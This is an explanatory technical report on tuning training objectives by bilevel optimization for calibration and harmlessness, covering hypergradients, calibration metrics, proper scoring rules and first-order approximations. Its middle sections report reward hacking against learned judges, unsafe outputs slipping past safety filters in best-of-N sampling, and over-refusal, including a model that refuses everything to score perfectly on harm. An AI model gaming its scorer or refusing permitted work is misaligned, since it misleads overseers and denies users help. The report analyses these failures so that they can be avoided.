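# How reliable is meta-optimizing a training objective for a safety property?

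## Tuning a training loss through a second optimization

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on its training examples. The loss also has settings, such as how much each example counts, how heavily to penalize large weights, and how certain the target labels should be. Engineers mostly choose these by habit or by trying a handful of values. Bilevel optimization instead wraps a second optimization around the first, adjusting the settings so that the trained network scores well on some other measure. This measure is usually accuracy on held-out data, but it can also be a safety property, such as whether a classifier's confidence is reliable or how rarely a chatbot gives harmful answers.

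Confidence makes a good first case. A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, compares this to weather forecasting: of all the days with a forecast 70% chance of rain, about 70% should turn out rainy. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, and one remedy is label smoothing, which softens the training labels. With K classes and a smoothing amount λ, the target for class k changes from y_k (1 for the right class, 0 for the rest) to

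$$y_k^{\text{smooth}} = (1-\lambda)\,y_k + \frac{\lambda}{K}.$$

With ten classes and λ = 0.1, label smoothing sets a target of 0.91 for the right class and 0.01 for each wrong class, so training no longer rewards confidence all the way up to 1. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) found that smoothing lowered calibration error. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) found the same for instruction-tuned language models in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, though the smaller Llama 3 models benefited less. The amount of smoothing has to be chosen well, because too little leaves the network overconfident and too much can leave it 60% confident in answers that are right 90% of the time. In *Meta-Calibration*, Bohdal, Yang and Hospedales (2021) used a second optimization to choose the amount.

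### The inner and outer problems

Write w for the network's weights and λ for the tuned parameter, here the amount of smoothing. The inner problem is ordinary training: find the weights that minimize the training loss g(w, λ), in this case the standard classification loss measured against smoothed labels. The outer problem looks for the λ whose trained network has the lowest F, the outer objective, in this case calibration error on examples held out of training:

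$$\min_\lambda F(w^*(\lambda), \lambda) \quad\text{where}\quad w^*(\lambda) = \arg\min_w g(w, \lambda).$$

F takes λ as a second argument because some outer objectives depend on it directly, for example through a penalty on large values. For calibration, however, Bohdal and colleagues score the network against unsmoothed labels, so λ can affect F only by changing the trained weights.

When λ is a single number, this machinery is arguably overkill, since one could train at five smoothing levels and keep the best. The derivative of F is worth computing when λ has many components, as it often does. For example, the same paper also learns a separate smoothing amount for every class. *SEAL* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tunes one weight per fine-tuning example for a language model. Its g is the weighted fine-tuning loss, and its F measures how poorly the fine-tuned model predicts a separate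 set of safe responses.

### Turning a safety property into a number

F needs a number to minimize. For calibration the usual one is expected calibration error (ECE). As *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) sets it out, one sorts n predictions into M groups B₁ to B_M by confidence, using ranges of equal width, and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

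Here |B_m| is the number of predictions in a group, acc the fraction of them that are right, and conf their mean confidence. Suppose 100 predictions fall into three groups:

| Confidence range | Predictions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.6 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 50 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.045 |

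The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.08. ECE uses the absolute value of each gap; signed gaps would partly cancel, to 0.04, because the first group is underconfident and the other two are overconfident. ECE is still the usual measure of calibration, but it has weaknesses. For example, a classifier that always predicts the most common class, with confidence equal to that class's frequency, has an ECE of zero.

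Harmlessness as a measured score is cruder. Researchers send the model a fixed set of harmful requests and count the share of responses that a judge labels unsafe. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) uses 520 requests and an automated safety classifier as the judge. The score depends heavily on the judge. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight evaluators on the same outputs from two models under one attack, and the share judged harmful ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%.

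### The hypergradient

To improve λ by gradient descent, the outer optimization needs the derivative of F with respect to λ, counting the effect of λ on the trained weights. This is the hypergradient. The derivation is short. At the trained weights, the training loss is flat in every direction, so its gradient in w is zero. That holds whatever λ is, so the gradient stays at zero as λ changes, and differentiating it with respect to λ gives

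$$\nabla^2_{w\lambda}\, g + \nabla^2_{ww}\, g\;\frac{dw^*}{d\lambda} = 0.$$

Solving for dw*/dλ shows how the trained weights respond to λ. Putting that response into the chain rule for F gives the hypergradient:

$$\frac{dF}{d\lambda} = \nabla_\lambda F \;-\; \nabla^2_{\lambda w}\, g\,\bigl(\nabla^2_{ww}\, g\bigr)^{-1}\,\nabla_w F.$$

The direct term, ∇_λF, is the effect of λ appearing in F itself. Everything after the minus sign is the indirect term, the effect of λ through the trained weights. It is easiest to read from the right. The gradient of F in w measures how the outer score would change if each weight moved slightly. The matrix in the middle is the inverse of the Hessian, the table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the training loss curves. It converts a push on the weights into a distance moved, which is large in directions where the loss curves little and small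 where it curves sharply. The mixed derivative on the left measures how hard a change in λ pushes on each weight. The minus sign appears because training moves the weights against the gradient.

In the smoothing case the direct term is zero, so the gradient consists entirely of the indirect term. Lorraine, Vicol and Duvenaud (2019), in *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation*, note that this is typical when tuning training settings, and that it rules out the shortcut of following only the direct term.

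A problem with two weights is small enough to check by hand. Let

$$g = \tfrac14 w_1^2 + \tfrac12 w_2^2 - \lambda(w_1 + w_2), \qquad F = \tfrac12 (w_1-1)^2 + \tfrac12 (w_2-1)^2.$$

Training gives w₁ = 2λ and w₂ = λ. The curvatures are ½ and 1, so the inverse Hessian has diagonal entries 2 and 1. Both mixed derivatives are −1. The formula gives 2(2λ − 1) + (λ − 1) = 5λ − 3, which is zero at λ = 0.6. This is the best compromise, because no single λ brings both weights to 1.

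Papers differ over the minus sign. *Your Hypergradient is Skewed* (Bohne, Kazantsev and colleagues, 2026) and *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization* (Shaban, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) print it as above. *A Lower Bound and a Near-Optimal Algorithm for Bilevel Empirical Risk Minimization* (Dagréou, Moreau and colleagues, 2024) folds it into a separately computed vector. *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues, 2022) omits it from the formula for the response of the weights. This report writes it out. Someone who copies a formula without the sign into code will find the error quickly, because in the two-weight problem, descent starting from λ = 0 then pushes λ down forever.

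### Two ways to compute it

Unrolled differentiation treats training as one long calculation. Each step computes new weights from the current ones, and F scores the weights after T steps. Because each step is differentiable, the chain rule can be applied backward from F through every step, from last to first, adding up how much λ influenced each update. Training need not have reached a minimum, because the method differentiates the actual run. However, the backward pass needs the weights from every step. Storing a billion weights at four bytes each takes 4 gigabytes per step, or 40 terabytes for ten thousand steps.

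Storage can be reduced by doing more computation. Shaban and colleagues calculate that saving only some of the steps and recomputing the rest cuts the number of stored snapshots to roughly the square root of T, for about twice the computation. Carrying the derivative forward alongside training avoids storing the history. This takes little memory for a single λ, but the work grows in proportion to the number of tuned parameters. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) stores fewer snapshots than the square-root method by recursively replaying segments of training. By its formula, ten thousand steps would need on the order of 40 stored states and five runs of training. The paper reports exact derivatives computed this way for models with billions of weights and thousands of training steps, so the calculation is no longer impossible at that scale.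 However, each update of λ still takes several training runs, and the outer problem may need hundreds of updates. The exact derivatives of standard training routines were also often infinite or useless, and the team had to redesign the routines to get helpful ones.

Implicit differentiation skips the history and applies the hypergradient formula at the trained weights. Instead of inverting the Hessian, one solves the linear system

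$$\bigl(\nabla^2_{ww}\, g\bigr)\,v = \nabla_w F$$

for the vector v, then multiplies v by the mixed derivative and subtracts the result from the direct term. Memory no longer grows with the number of steps. But for a billion weights the Hessian has 10¹⁸ entries, and exact inversion takes a number of operations that grows with the cube of the number of weights. In practice people never write the matrix down. They multiply vectors by it, which automatic differentiation can do cheaply, and build up v from a Neumann series:

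$$\bigl(\nabla^2_{ww}\, g\bigr)^{-1} = \alpha \sum_{j=0}^{\infty} \bigl(I - \alpha \nabla^2_{ww}\, g\bigr)^j$$

where I is the identity matrix and α a small enough step size. The number of terms needed for a given accuracy grows with the ratio between the steepest and the flattest curvature, so a badly conditioned network can need a very long series. Bohne and colleagues call this product of inverse Hessian and vector the bottleneck of the whole calculation, and every method that cuts the series short inherits a bias.

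The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the Hessian has an inverse. Large networks may not satisfy either assumption. Vicol and colleagues point out that when a network has more weights than the data can determine, the Hessian is singular and the response of the weights to λ is not unique.

The two methods are closely related. Lorraine and colleagues showed that differentiating through i training steps, starting from optimal weights, gives the same result as the first i terms of the series. With both methods, researchers usually save compute by stopping early, either using fewer terms or backpropagating through fewer training steps.

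### Where another objective can slip in

A scheme built from these parts can depart from the intended safety objective in three places.

One gap is between the safety target and the surrogate, the differentiable quantity optimized in its place. Expected calibration error (ECE) has no useful derivative, because predictions jump between confidence groups and each is either right or wrong, so Bohdal and colleagues minimize a smooth approximation of it. For harmlessness, Shen and colleagues minimize the loss on written safe answers. A model can get better at predicting those answers without refusing every request that a judge would want refused.

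*Meta-Calibration* trains its image classifiers for 350 epochs, or passes through the data. But it computes the derivative for the smoothing level λ from one small simulated training step that updates only the network's final layer. A smoothing level that improves calibration after that step may not improve it after 350 epochs.

The remaining error is the difference between the computed hypergradient and the true one. Dagréou and colleagues bound it in terms of how far the weights are from the inner minimum and how far v is from the exact solution of the linear system. Their bound relies on standard assumptions, including a strongly convex training loss, which neural networks do not have. They also warn that if these approximations are too loose, the computed hypergradient may not give a descent direction.

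Simulating more steps does not always make the hypergradient estimate more accurate. Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs (2026), in *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling*, show that even when the weights steadily approach their limit, the unrolled derivative can first move away from its own limit. *Bilevel Optimization of Topology and Hyperparameters (BOTH)* (2026) compared estimates with the true hypergradient at 225 settings of the outer parameters, each with 100 random starting points for the inner problem. The estimates agreed well with the true hypergradient for short runs but got worse as the runs lengthened, and some ended up orders of magnitude too large.

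### Why a biased update can look converged

Gradient descent on λ stops where the computed hypergradient is zero. If the computation is biased, that is generally not where the true one is zero. Return to the two-weight problem and keep only the first term of the Neumann series, with α = 1, which amounts to replacing the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix. The computed hypergradient becomes (2λ − 1) + (λ − 1) = 3λ − 2, and descent settles at λ = 0.667 instead of 0.6. (A second term would move it to 0.625.)

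Nothing in the run looks wrong. Starting from λ = 0, F falls from 1 to 0.111 and stays there, the computed hypergradient shrinks to zero, and other starting points lead to the same λ. The convergence is real, but it is convergence to the minimum of

$$\tfrac14(2\lambda-1)^2 + \tfrac12(\lambda-1)^2,$$

in which the first weight's error counts half as much as it should. This is a distorted objective: the function a biased scheme minimizes in effect, with its minimum in a different place from that of the intended one.

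The result here is only slightly worse than the best possible, 0.111 instead of 0.100. But the approximation multiplies each weight's squared error by the curvature in that weight's direction, so in a larger problem of this kind, the same error would count a thousand times less in a direction with a thousandth of the curvature.

More updates do not correct the bias from truncating the hypergradient. Random error from small batches tends to average out over a long run with shrinking steps, but a bias pushes every update in the same direction. Shaban and colleagues prove that on some problems, descent with a truncated hypergradient never reaches a stationary point of the intended objective. In the two-weight problem, the true hypergradient at λ = 0.667 is one third, so F would still fall if λ shrank, but the run never computes the true hypergradient.

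## Stating the safety target as a quantity to minimize

An outer loop minimizes the F its designer chooses. If the minimum of F is a solution the designer did not intend, an exact hypergradient and flawless optimization only lead to that solution faster. The obvious choices of F for calibration and for harmlessness both have this problem.

### Calibration error on its own

Label smoothing at λ = 1 sets every target to 1/K, whichever class is right. With ten equally common classes, a network that fits these targets perfectly gives each class 10% for every image. It is right 10% of the time, so its ECE is zero. That is the lowest possible ECE, so no other λ can score better, even though the network has learned nothing about images. A model that always states the base rate also has zero ECE, as noted earlier. If 30 of 100 patients are ill, it calls every patient healthy with 70% confidence and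 misses all 30 who are ill.

Gradient descent might never reach this point, because Bohdal and colleagues start at λ = 0, and on the way to 1 the network would pass through a long stretch of underconfidence, where ECE is high. They also keep the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy. But F does not include that safeguard, and a scheme with thousands of tuned parameters may have other ways to trade accuracy for a lower ECE.

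ECE is also noisy in small batches. Bohdal and colleagues use batches of 128 and 15 confidence groups, so each group would hold about 8.5 examples if confidences were spread evenly. At a true accuracy of 0.8, the measured accuracy of such a group would have a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 8.5) ≈ 0.14 by chance alone. The average absolute gap between measured and true accuracy is about four fifths of that, or 0.11, so a perfectly calibrated classifier would have a measured ECE of about 0.11 on a typical batch. Averaging over many batches does not reduce this, because the gaps are absolute values and cannot cancel.

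In practice the floor is lower, because most of a real network's confidences are close to 1. Suppose 116 of the 128 predictions fall in the top group, with an accuracy of 0.98, and the other 12 fall in four groups of three, with an accuracy of 0.7. The top group's chance gap is only about 0.01, because it has many examples and an accuracy near 1 varies little. The small groups have chance gaps of about 0.2 but contain less than a tenth of the predictions. The resulting ECE is about 0.03, still about twice the 0.014 that class-wise smoothing reached on the full test set for one standard image network.

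The floor also depends on λ. A perfectly calibrated classifier would score 0.11 here if its confidences were evenly spread, but 0.03 if they were bunched. An outer loop on small batches therefore favors bunched confidences for reasons unrelated to calibration. Larger outer batches reduce this problem. With 5,000 examples, the score for evenly spread confidences falls below 0.02.

### Proper scoring rules

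A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a loss. It is proper if stating the true probability gives the lowest expected loss, and strictly proper if no other answer does as well. For an event with outcome y (1 if it happens, 0 if not) and stated probability q, the two common rules are

$$\text{Brier} = (q-y)^2, \qquad \text{log loss} = -y\log q-(1-y)\log(1-q).$$

With several classes, the Brier score sums the squared differences over all of them, and log loss uses the probability of the right class. Both are strictly proper. If the event happens in a fraction p of the cases where the classifier says q, the average Brier score over those cases is

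$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p).$$

The first term measures miscalibration. The second term is small only when the classifier separates likely cases from unlikely ones, which the base-rate classifier never does. For the same 100 patients, a second classifier might give 30 of them a 95% probability of illness and the other 70 a 1% probability. In the first group 27 are ill, and in the second 3 are.

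| Classifier | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says 30% for everyone | 0.70 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.611 |
| Separates the patients, overconfident | 0.94 | 0.038 | 0.057 | 0.249 |

The first classifier is better by ECE, but the second is much better by either proper score. Proper scores are also more practical because they are differentiable without grouping examples. They are averages over single examples, so a small batch gives a noisy but unbiased estimate.

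Proper scores mix calibration with accuracy. Both scores are lower in the second row of the table than in the first, even though calibration is worse. An outer loop could reduce the Brier score entirely by making the classifier more accurate. If calibration itself is the safety target, someone still has to measure it separately at the end.

Log loss and the Brier score differ mainly in how they treat confident mistakes. The hypergradient depends on the derivative with respect to the network's raw output, before conversion to a probability, which is q − y for log loss and 2(q − y)q(1 − q) for the Brier score. If the classifier assigns q = 0.001 to an event that happens (y = 1), the derivatives are about −1 and −0.002, so the most confident mistakes contribute almost nothing to the hypergradient under the Brier score. That is bad if confident mistakes are the danger, but it helps if many of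 them are really labeling errors. Log loss therefore seems the better outer objective when the outer-loop labels are clean, and the Brier score when they are not.

We have little direct evidence on using either as F, but Bohdal and colleagues did use the Brier score as an ordinary training loss for comparison. On the same image network, it gave a test ECE of 1.23%, against 4.23% for standard training and 1.37% to 1.49% for their tuned smoothing. In that case, at least, a proper score did as well without a second optimization.

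### Scoring harm with a learned model

Harmlessness has no formula like the Brier score, so a scheme that scores thousands of responses needs a learned model to judge them. A safety classifier estimates the probability that a response is unsafe. A reward model learns from pairs of responses labeled with which one people prefer, and outputs a single number for quality. A cost model learns the same way from labels of which response is more harmful.

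All of these models make errors, and hard optimization tends to find them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, reports that the score usually keeps rising while actual quality levels off and then falls. This happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in direct training on preference pairs and in picking the best of many responses. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives an example in which a reward model had accidentally learned to score apologies highly, the language model being trained kept producing them, and training collapsed.

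How much optimization a score can take depends on the data behind it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, let a 70-billion-parameter reward model stand in for true preferences and trained much smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. The gain in true reward grew roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log m,\; d)},$$

where m is the number of comparisons and d is a measure of how far the optimized model's responses have moved from the original model's. Once d passes log m, further optimization brings no more true gain and may lose some. More data raises this ceiling slowly. By the formula, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by about a quarter.

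Aouad and colleagues scored general quality, and they optimized by selecting or reweighting sampled responses instead of tuning a loss, so their constants will not apply to a harm score. But their result is a reason to set a limit on how far the model may move, based on the amount of preference data, before starting the outer loop.

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) measured how often best-of-N sampling returns unsafe responses despite a safety filter. For each of 714 adversarial prompts, the researchers sampled up to 256 responses, discarded those that a safety classifier flagged, and returned the remaining response that a reward model scored highest. A second classifier judged whether the returned response was unsafe. The unsafe rate was 9.1% with one response per prompt and 13.4% with 256. With a different reward model but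 the same candidates and filter, the rate at 256 was 6.8%.

So the outcome depended on both the filter's average accuracy and whether the unsafe responses it missed had the highest reward scores. In a toy version, 1% of candidates were unsafe but passed the filter, and their reward scores varied widely. Picking the candidate with the highest reward out of 8,192 returned an unsafe one 99.96% of the time. Tuning a loss searches less directly, so it may find a scorer's errors more slowly, but it selects for the same errors.

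### Refusing everything

Even with a perfect harm scorer, a useless model can get the best possible score by refusing every request, because it never gives a harmful response. *Better Call Reward* (2026) proves a similar result for legal reasoning. When a score counts only surface features and abstaining is not penalized, the best policy is never to commit to an answer. In the paper's training run, the share of responses in the required answer format fell by 79 percentage points, which accounted for the whole drop in accuracy.

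Milder versions are common. Safety training often increases refusals of harmless requests as well as harmful ones, as Kim and Kumar (2026) note in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of "How to kill a python process". According to *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026), this happens because models learn to refuse based on cues in the training requests, including cues that are harmless in themselves. If F contains only harmful requests, it does not penalize refusing harmless ones.

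The outer loop therefore needs harmless requests too, preferably ones that sound risky. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit that measures both kinds of failure together, points to two public collections of these, XSTest and OR-Bench. Let H be the rate of harmful responses and R the rate at which the model refuses harmless requests. There are two ways to combine them:

$$\min_\lambda\; H+cR \qquad\text{or}\qquad \min_\lambda\; H \;\text{ subject to }\; R\le r.$$

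The first is a weighted sum, and the second puts a floor under helpfulness. They can give quite different answers. Suppose four settings of λ are available:

| Setting | H | R |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 9% | 1% |
| Medium | 6% | 5% |
| Strong | 1% | 8% |
| Refuses everything | 0% | 100% |

The weighted sum selects the model that refuses everything when the weight c is below about 0.011, the strong setting when c is between 0.011 and 1.14, and the light setting when c is higher. No weight selects the medium setting, which is the one wanted by someone who can accept at most 5% refusals. The constraint R ≤ 5% selects it directly. A constraint is also easier to justify, because the model's users can understand a limit of "at most 5% of harmless requests" but not a weight of c = 0.4.

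A common way to impose the constraint in gradient descent is to put a weight on R that grows while R is above the limit and shrinks while R is below it. In the example, this could keep alternating between the light and strong settings. Penalizing the squared excess works better. If F is H plus ρ times the square of R's excess over 5 percentage points, the medium setting minimizes F once ρ is above 5/9. The extra term adds little computation, because the hypergradient is linear in the gradient of F and one linear solve covers both terms.

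For calibration, the equivalent target is to minimize ECE while keeping accuracy within, say, half a percentage point of the untuned network's. This constraint rules out λ = 1. Accuracy has no useful derivative, so the penalty would use log loss instead, but the check on the constraint would still use accuracy.

A constraint does not correct the scorer, though. Wachi and colleagues stated safety as a constraint, and unsafe responses still got past it.

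### Overfitting λ to the outer-loop data

The outer loop measures F on a finite set of examples, and λ can overfit that set just as model weights can overfit training data. The risk is small when λ is a single smoothing level tuned on 5,000 examples, but much larger when λ contains one weight per training example, as in Shen and colleagues' scheme for language models.

*Understanding the Generalization of Bilevel Programming in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Zhou, Shu and colleagues, 2026) splits the error of a computed hypergradient into bias and variance. Bias is the gap between the true hypergradient and the computed one averaged over all the datasets and splits one might have drawn. It comes from stopping inner training or the linear solve early. Variance measures how much the computed hypergradient changes with which examples land in the training and outer-loop sets. The expected squared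 error is the squared bias plus the variance.

Most earlier theory covered only the bias. For unrolled differentiation, Zhou and colleagues bound the variance by

$$2G^2\left[\frac{1}{m_{\text{train}}}\left(1+\frac{L}{\mu}\right)^2+\frac{1}{m_{\text{outer}}}\right].$$

Here the two m's are the sizes of the sets, G and L limit how fast the losses and their gradients can change, and μ is the lowest curvature of the training loss. The number of training steps does not appear. Simulating more steps can therefore shrink the bias while the variance stays where it was, and only more data lowers the bound. (The proof again assumes a strongly convex training loss, so for neural networks it is a rough guide at best.)

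In their experiments, they gave every weight of a linear classifier its own regularization setting and raised the number of simulated steps from 64 to 256. Test accuracy fell from 82% to 71% on a heart-disease dataset with 100 labeled examples, but rose from 91% to 96% on a dataset with 6,000. They also retrained models from scratch with the learned settings λ on another small dataset. Some overfitting or underfitting remained and differed between splits, which suggests that the fault was in λ and not just in the weights.

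Their remedy is to split the data randomly into training and outer-loop sets several times, compute a hypergradient for each split, and average the hypergradients. They recommend 5 or 10 splits. An online version with five splits reached 85% on the heart data. That version also updates λ after every training step, so averaging may not explain the whole gain.

In theory, averaging over U splits divides the variance bound by U. But the proof treats the splits as independent, and random splits of one dataset share most of their examples, so the real reduction is probably smaller. Resplitting also can't correct for an unrepresentative dataset. Test loss got worse beyond 20 splits on one small dataset and beyond 80 on the heart data. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to rising bias, which looks doubtful because their bound takes the worst split, while averaging similar estimates leaves the expected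 bias unchanged. The worse test loss is still reason enough to stay with 5 or 10 splits.

They also recommend stopping the outer loop early. More outer steps bring λ closer to the best value for these particular examples, but the other errors in their analysis grow with every step.

### Errors that come from the inner model

Zhou and colleagues treat the hypergradient of a model fully trained on a finite dataset as the true one. This seems right for smoothing or weight decay, which matter mostly because data are limited. In other problems, the inner model estimates a real-world quantity, such as the average outcome for patients with given symptoms, and its errors bias the hypergradient even if training runs to completion.

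*Parametric Rates for Nonparametric Conditional-Moment Bilevel Optimization* (El Khoury, Zenati et al., 2026) analyzes this plug-in bias for squared-error problems. The usual method fits the inner function and its derivative with respect to λ, then inserts both into the hypergradient formula. An error in either one biases the hypergradient proportionally. The computed updates can shrink to almost nothing while the true objective could still improve. This is the same false convergence as in the two-weight example, but with a different cause.

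They add a correction term that requires one more regression, of the outcome on the same inputs. The remaining bias is then a product of errors, so if each error is 0.1, the bias drops from around 0.1 to around 0.01. The correction also needs separate data for fitting and evaluation, so they fit the regressions on one half of the data, evaluate the hypergradient on the other half, then swap the halves and average the results. On a synthetic problem with 800 observations, this cut the typical error in the tuned parameters from 0.025 to 0.012 with one regression method, and from 0.015 to 0.012 with a more accurate one.

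El Khoury, Vaiter and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks*, study the uncorrected method when the networks have more weights than training examples. They bound the distance from a stationary point by three terms. More outer steps shrink the first, optimization error, and smaller steps or bigger batches shrink the second, sampling noise. The third is bias from errors in the two fitted functions, one for the inner problem and one for the outer, and only more data or better-suited models reduce it. The less accurate fit sets the limit, so the paper advises balancing the two sample sizes by using more examples for whichever function is harder to learn. The theory covers only squared-error problems with very wide two-layer networks and early stopping of the inner training, so it gives little guidance on the right ratio for a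 language model.

### Splitting the data

Bohdal and colleagues offer a reasonable starting point. They train on 80% of the original training data, compute the outer objective on another 10%, and use the last 10% to choose a checkpoint. The benchmark's own test set stays separate. Each part has its own job:

| Set | Use |
|---|---|
| Training | Fits the weights w |
| Outer loop | Supplies F and the hypergradient |
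| Selection | Decides when to stop the outer loop, and compares surrogates, weights and floors |
| Final test | Measures the safety target itself, once, on a model trained with the final λ |

Averaging over several splits reshuffles only the training and outer-loop sets. The selection set can be small when there is very little data, but merging it into the outer-loop set would make early stopping unreliable, because F on the outer-loop examples tends to keep improving while λ overfits.

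A random split makes the test for harmlessness too easy, because collections of harmful requests contain many rewordings of the same few ideas. It is better to reserve whole topics or attack types for the test and keep them out of the outer loop. The test should also use a different judge from the one inside F, since a model tuned against one classifier may have learned that classifier's mistakes. The test requests should include harmless ones as well as harmful ones.

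The test set also has to be large enough. At a harmful-response rate of 5%, a test with 1,000 requests has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, which is too large to reliably distinguish 5% from 4%. If someone changes λ or rewrites F after a disappointing result, the next version should be tested on fresh data.

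## Leaving out second derivatives

Once F and the data are settled, the remaining step is to compute the hypergradient. Its second derivatives take the most computation, and researchers call two different ways of avoiding them "first-order". The first deletes the second-derivative terms and uses what is left, which causes a bias that more outer steps can't remove. The second rewrites the bilevel problem so that its gradient contains no second derivatives. This also causes a bias, but it shrinks as a single constant grows.

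### What deletion leaves behind

Suppose training starts from weights w₀ and takes T gradient steps of size α. Carrying the chain rule back through all of them gives

$$\frac{dF}{d\lambda}=\nabla_\lambda F+\Bigl(\frac{dw_0}{d\lambda}\Bigr)^{\!\top}u_0-\alpha\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla^2_{\lambda w}\,g(w_{t-1},\lambda)\,u_t .$$

Here u_t measures how F would change if the weights after step t moved slightly. It equals ∇_wF after the last step, and each step backward multiplies it by I − α∇²_ww g. Likhosherstov, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Debiasing a First-order Heuristic for Approximate Bi-level Optimization*, define the first-order method by setting both kinds of second derivative to zero. The sum disappears, u₀ becomes ∇_wF at the trained weights, and what remains is

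$$\nabla_\lambda F(w_T,\lambda)+\Bigl(\frac{dw_0}{d\lambda}\Bigr)^{\!\top}\nabla_w F(w_T,\lambda).$$

How much of the true hypergradient this captures depends on where λ enters the problem:

| Where λ enters | Example | First-order hypergradient |
|---|---|---|
| As the starting weights, w₀ = λ | First-order MAML | ∇_wF(w_T) |
| In both F and the training loss | First-order DARTS | ∇_λF(w_T, λ) |
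| In the training loss only | Label smoothing, example weights | 0 |

MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning) searches for starting weights that a few training steps on a new task can turn into a good model. DARTS (differentiable architecture search) tunes the layout of a network.

The last row is a problem for anyone tuning a loss, because λ never moves from its starting value. A hypergradient of exactly zero at the first step is easy to spot, but the failure is harder to spot if F also contains a small penalty on λ. Adding 0.005λ² to F in the two-weight problem leaves the best λ at about 0.6, but the first-order hypergradient becomes 0.01λ, the derivative of the penalty alone. Descent then takes λ to 0, where F is about ten times its minimum. A plot of F would show the failure if the run started near 0.6, because F would rise, but the plot would be flat if the run started at 0.

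Likhosherstov and colleagues ran into this problem when they learned a weight for each training example. They worked around it by counting the last training step as part of F, so that λ appears in F directly. This brings back one mixed second derivative and amounts to one-step backpropagation.

### Starting weights: first-order MAML

If λ is the starting weights, leaving out second derivatives treats the derivative of the trained weights with respect to λ as the identity. This assumes that moving the starting weights moves the trained weights by the same amount, but training tends to pull different starts together.

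With a single task, leaving out second derivatives need not change where descent stops. The true hypergradient is the first-order one multiplied by a matrix, which is invertible if α is small enough relative to the curvature, so both are zero at the same points. When several tasks share one λ, each task has its own matrix, and leaving the matrices out changes how much each task counts in the average, which can change where descent stops.

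Likhosherstov and colleagues prove that this can go arbitrarily wrong. For any number of training steps and any bound D, they construct a problem on which the expected squared norm of the true gradient stays above D, however long first-order descent runs. Their demonstration has two equally likely tasks and one weight. Near their minima, the task losses are

$$\tfrac12(0.5)\,w^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac12(1.5)\,(w-11.59)^2,$$

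and training takes ten steps of size 0.1. That closes about 40% of the distance to the minimum on the shallow task and 80% on the steep one. The best start is therefore λ ≈ 2.84, fairly close to the shallow task's minimum, because training on the steep task will make up for most of a bad start. First-order descent settles at about 5.76, where the outer loss is a third higher.

Training a safeguard to survive several kinds of malicious fine-tuning has the same structure, with attacks as the tasks, and developers have used first-order MAML to train some safeguards for language models. Leaving out second derivatives causes less error when the inner training uses fewer steps and a smaller learning rate. The paper's worst-case bound on the error grows roughly as (1 + αL)^T − 1, where α is the learning rate, L is an upper limit on the curvature, and T is the number of steps. With αL = 0.01, this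 is about 0.1 for 10 steps and 1.7 for 100.

### A randomized correction

The same paper removes the bias by computing the exact gradient only occasionally. Let b be 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise. The corrected estimate is

$$\hat G=G_{\text{first}}+\frac{b}{q}\,\bigl(G_{\text{exact}}-G_{\text{first}}\bigr).$$

Dividing by q makes up for the rarity of the correction, so the average of Ĝ is exactly G_exact.

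To keep memory constant, the method recomputes each training state from the start instead of storing it. On average, it computes T + 1 + qT(T − 1)/2 ordinary gradients and qT rounds of second-derivative products. For T = 100 and q = 0.1, it needs about 600 ordinary gradients per outer update, compared with 101 for the first-order method and about 5,050 for the exact gradient, also computed in constant memory.

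The price is noise. The mean squared size of the estimate is at most

$$\Bigl(\frac1q-1\Bigr)D^2+V^2,$$

where D² is now the largest mean squared error of the first-order gradient and V² is the largest mean squared size of the exact one. At q = 0.1, the bound is V² + 9D². For long training runs, the paper's analysis favors randomizing over always computing the exact gradient only if D² is less than about half of V². If λ appears only in the training loss, the first-order gradient is zero and D² equals V², so randomizing doesn't pay.

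In practice nobody knows D² and V² beforehand, so an adaptive version estimates them during the run and uses the estimates to choose q. The paper compared this version with the plain first-order method and the exact gradient at equal computation, on four image tasks with one training example per class. The adaptive version was the most accurate on all four, by 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points over the next best method. The plain first-order method was more accurate than the exact gradient on one task and less accurate on the other three. So a biased gradient can give better accuracy than the exact one for the same amount of computation, because it allows more updates.

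### Architecture search and its collapse

DARTS builds a network in which every connection is a weighted mixture of candidate operations, such as a convolution or a skip connection that passes its input on unchanged. The mixture weights are λ. F is the validation loss, and after the search DARTS keeps only the strongest operations and someone retrains the resulting network from scratch. Because λ is part of the network, it enters both F and g. The two versions of DARTS use

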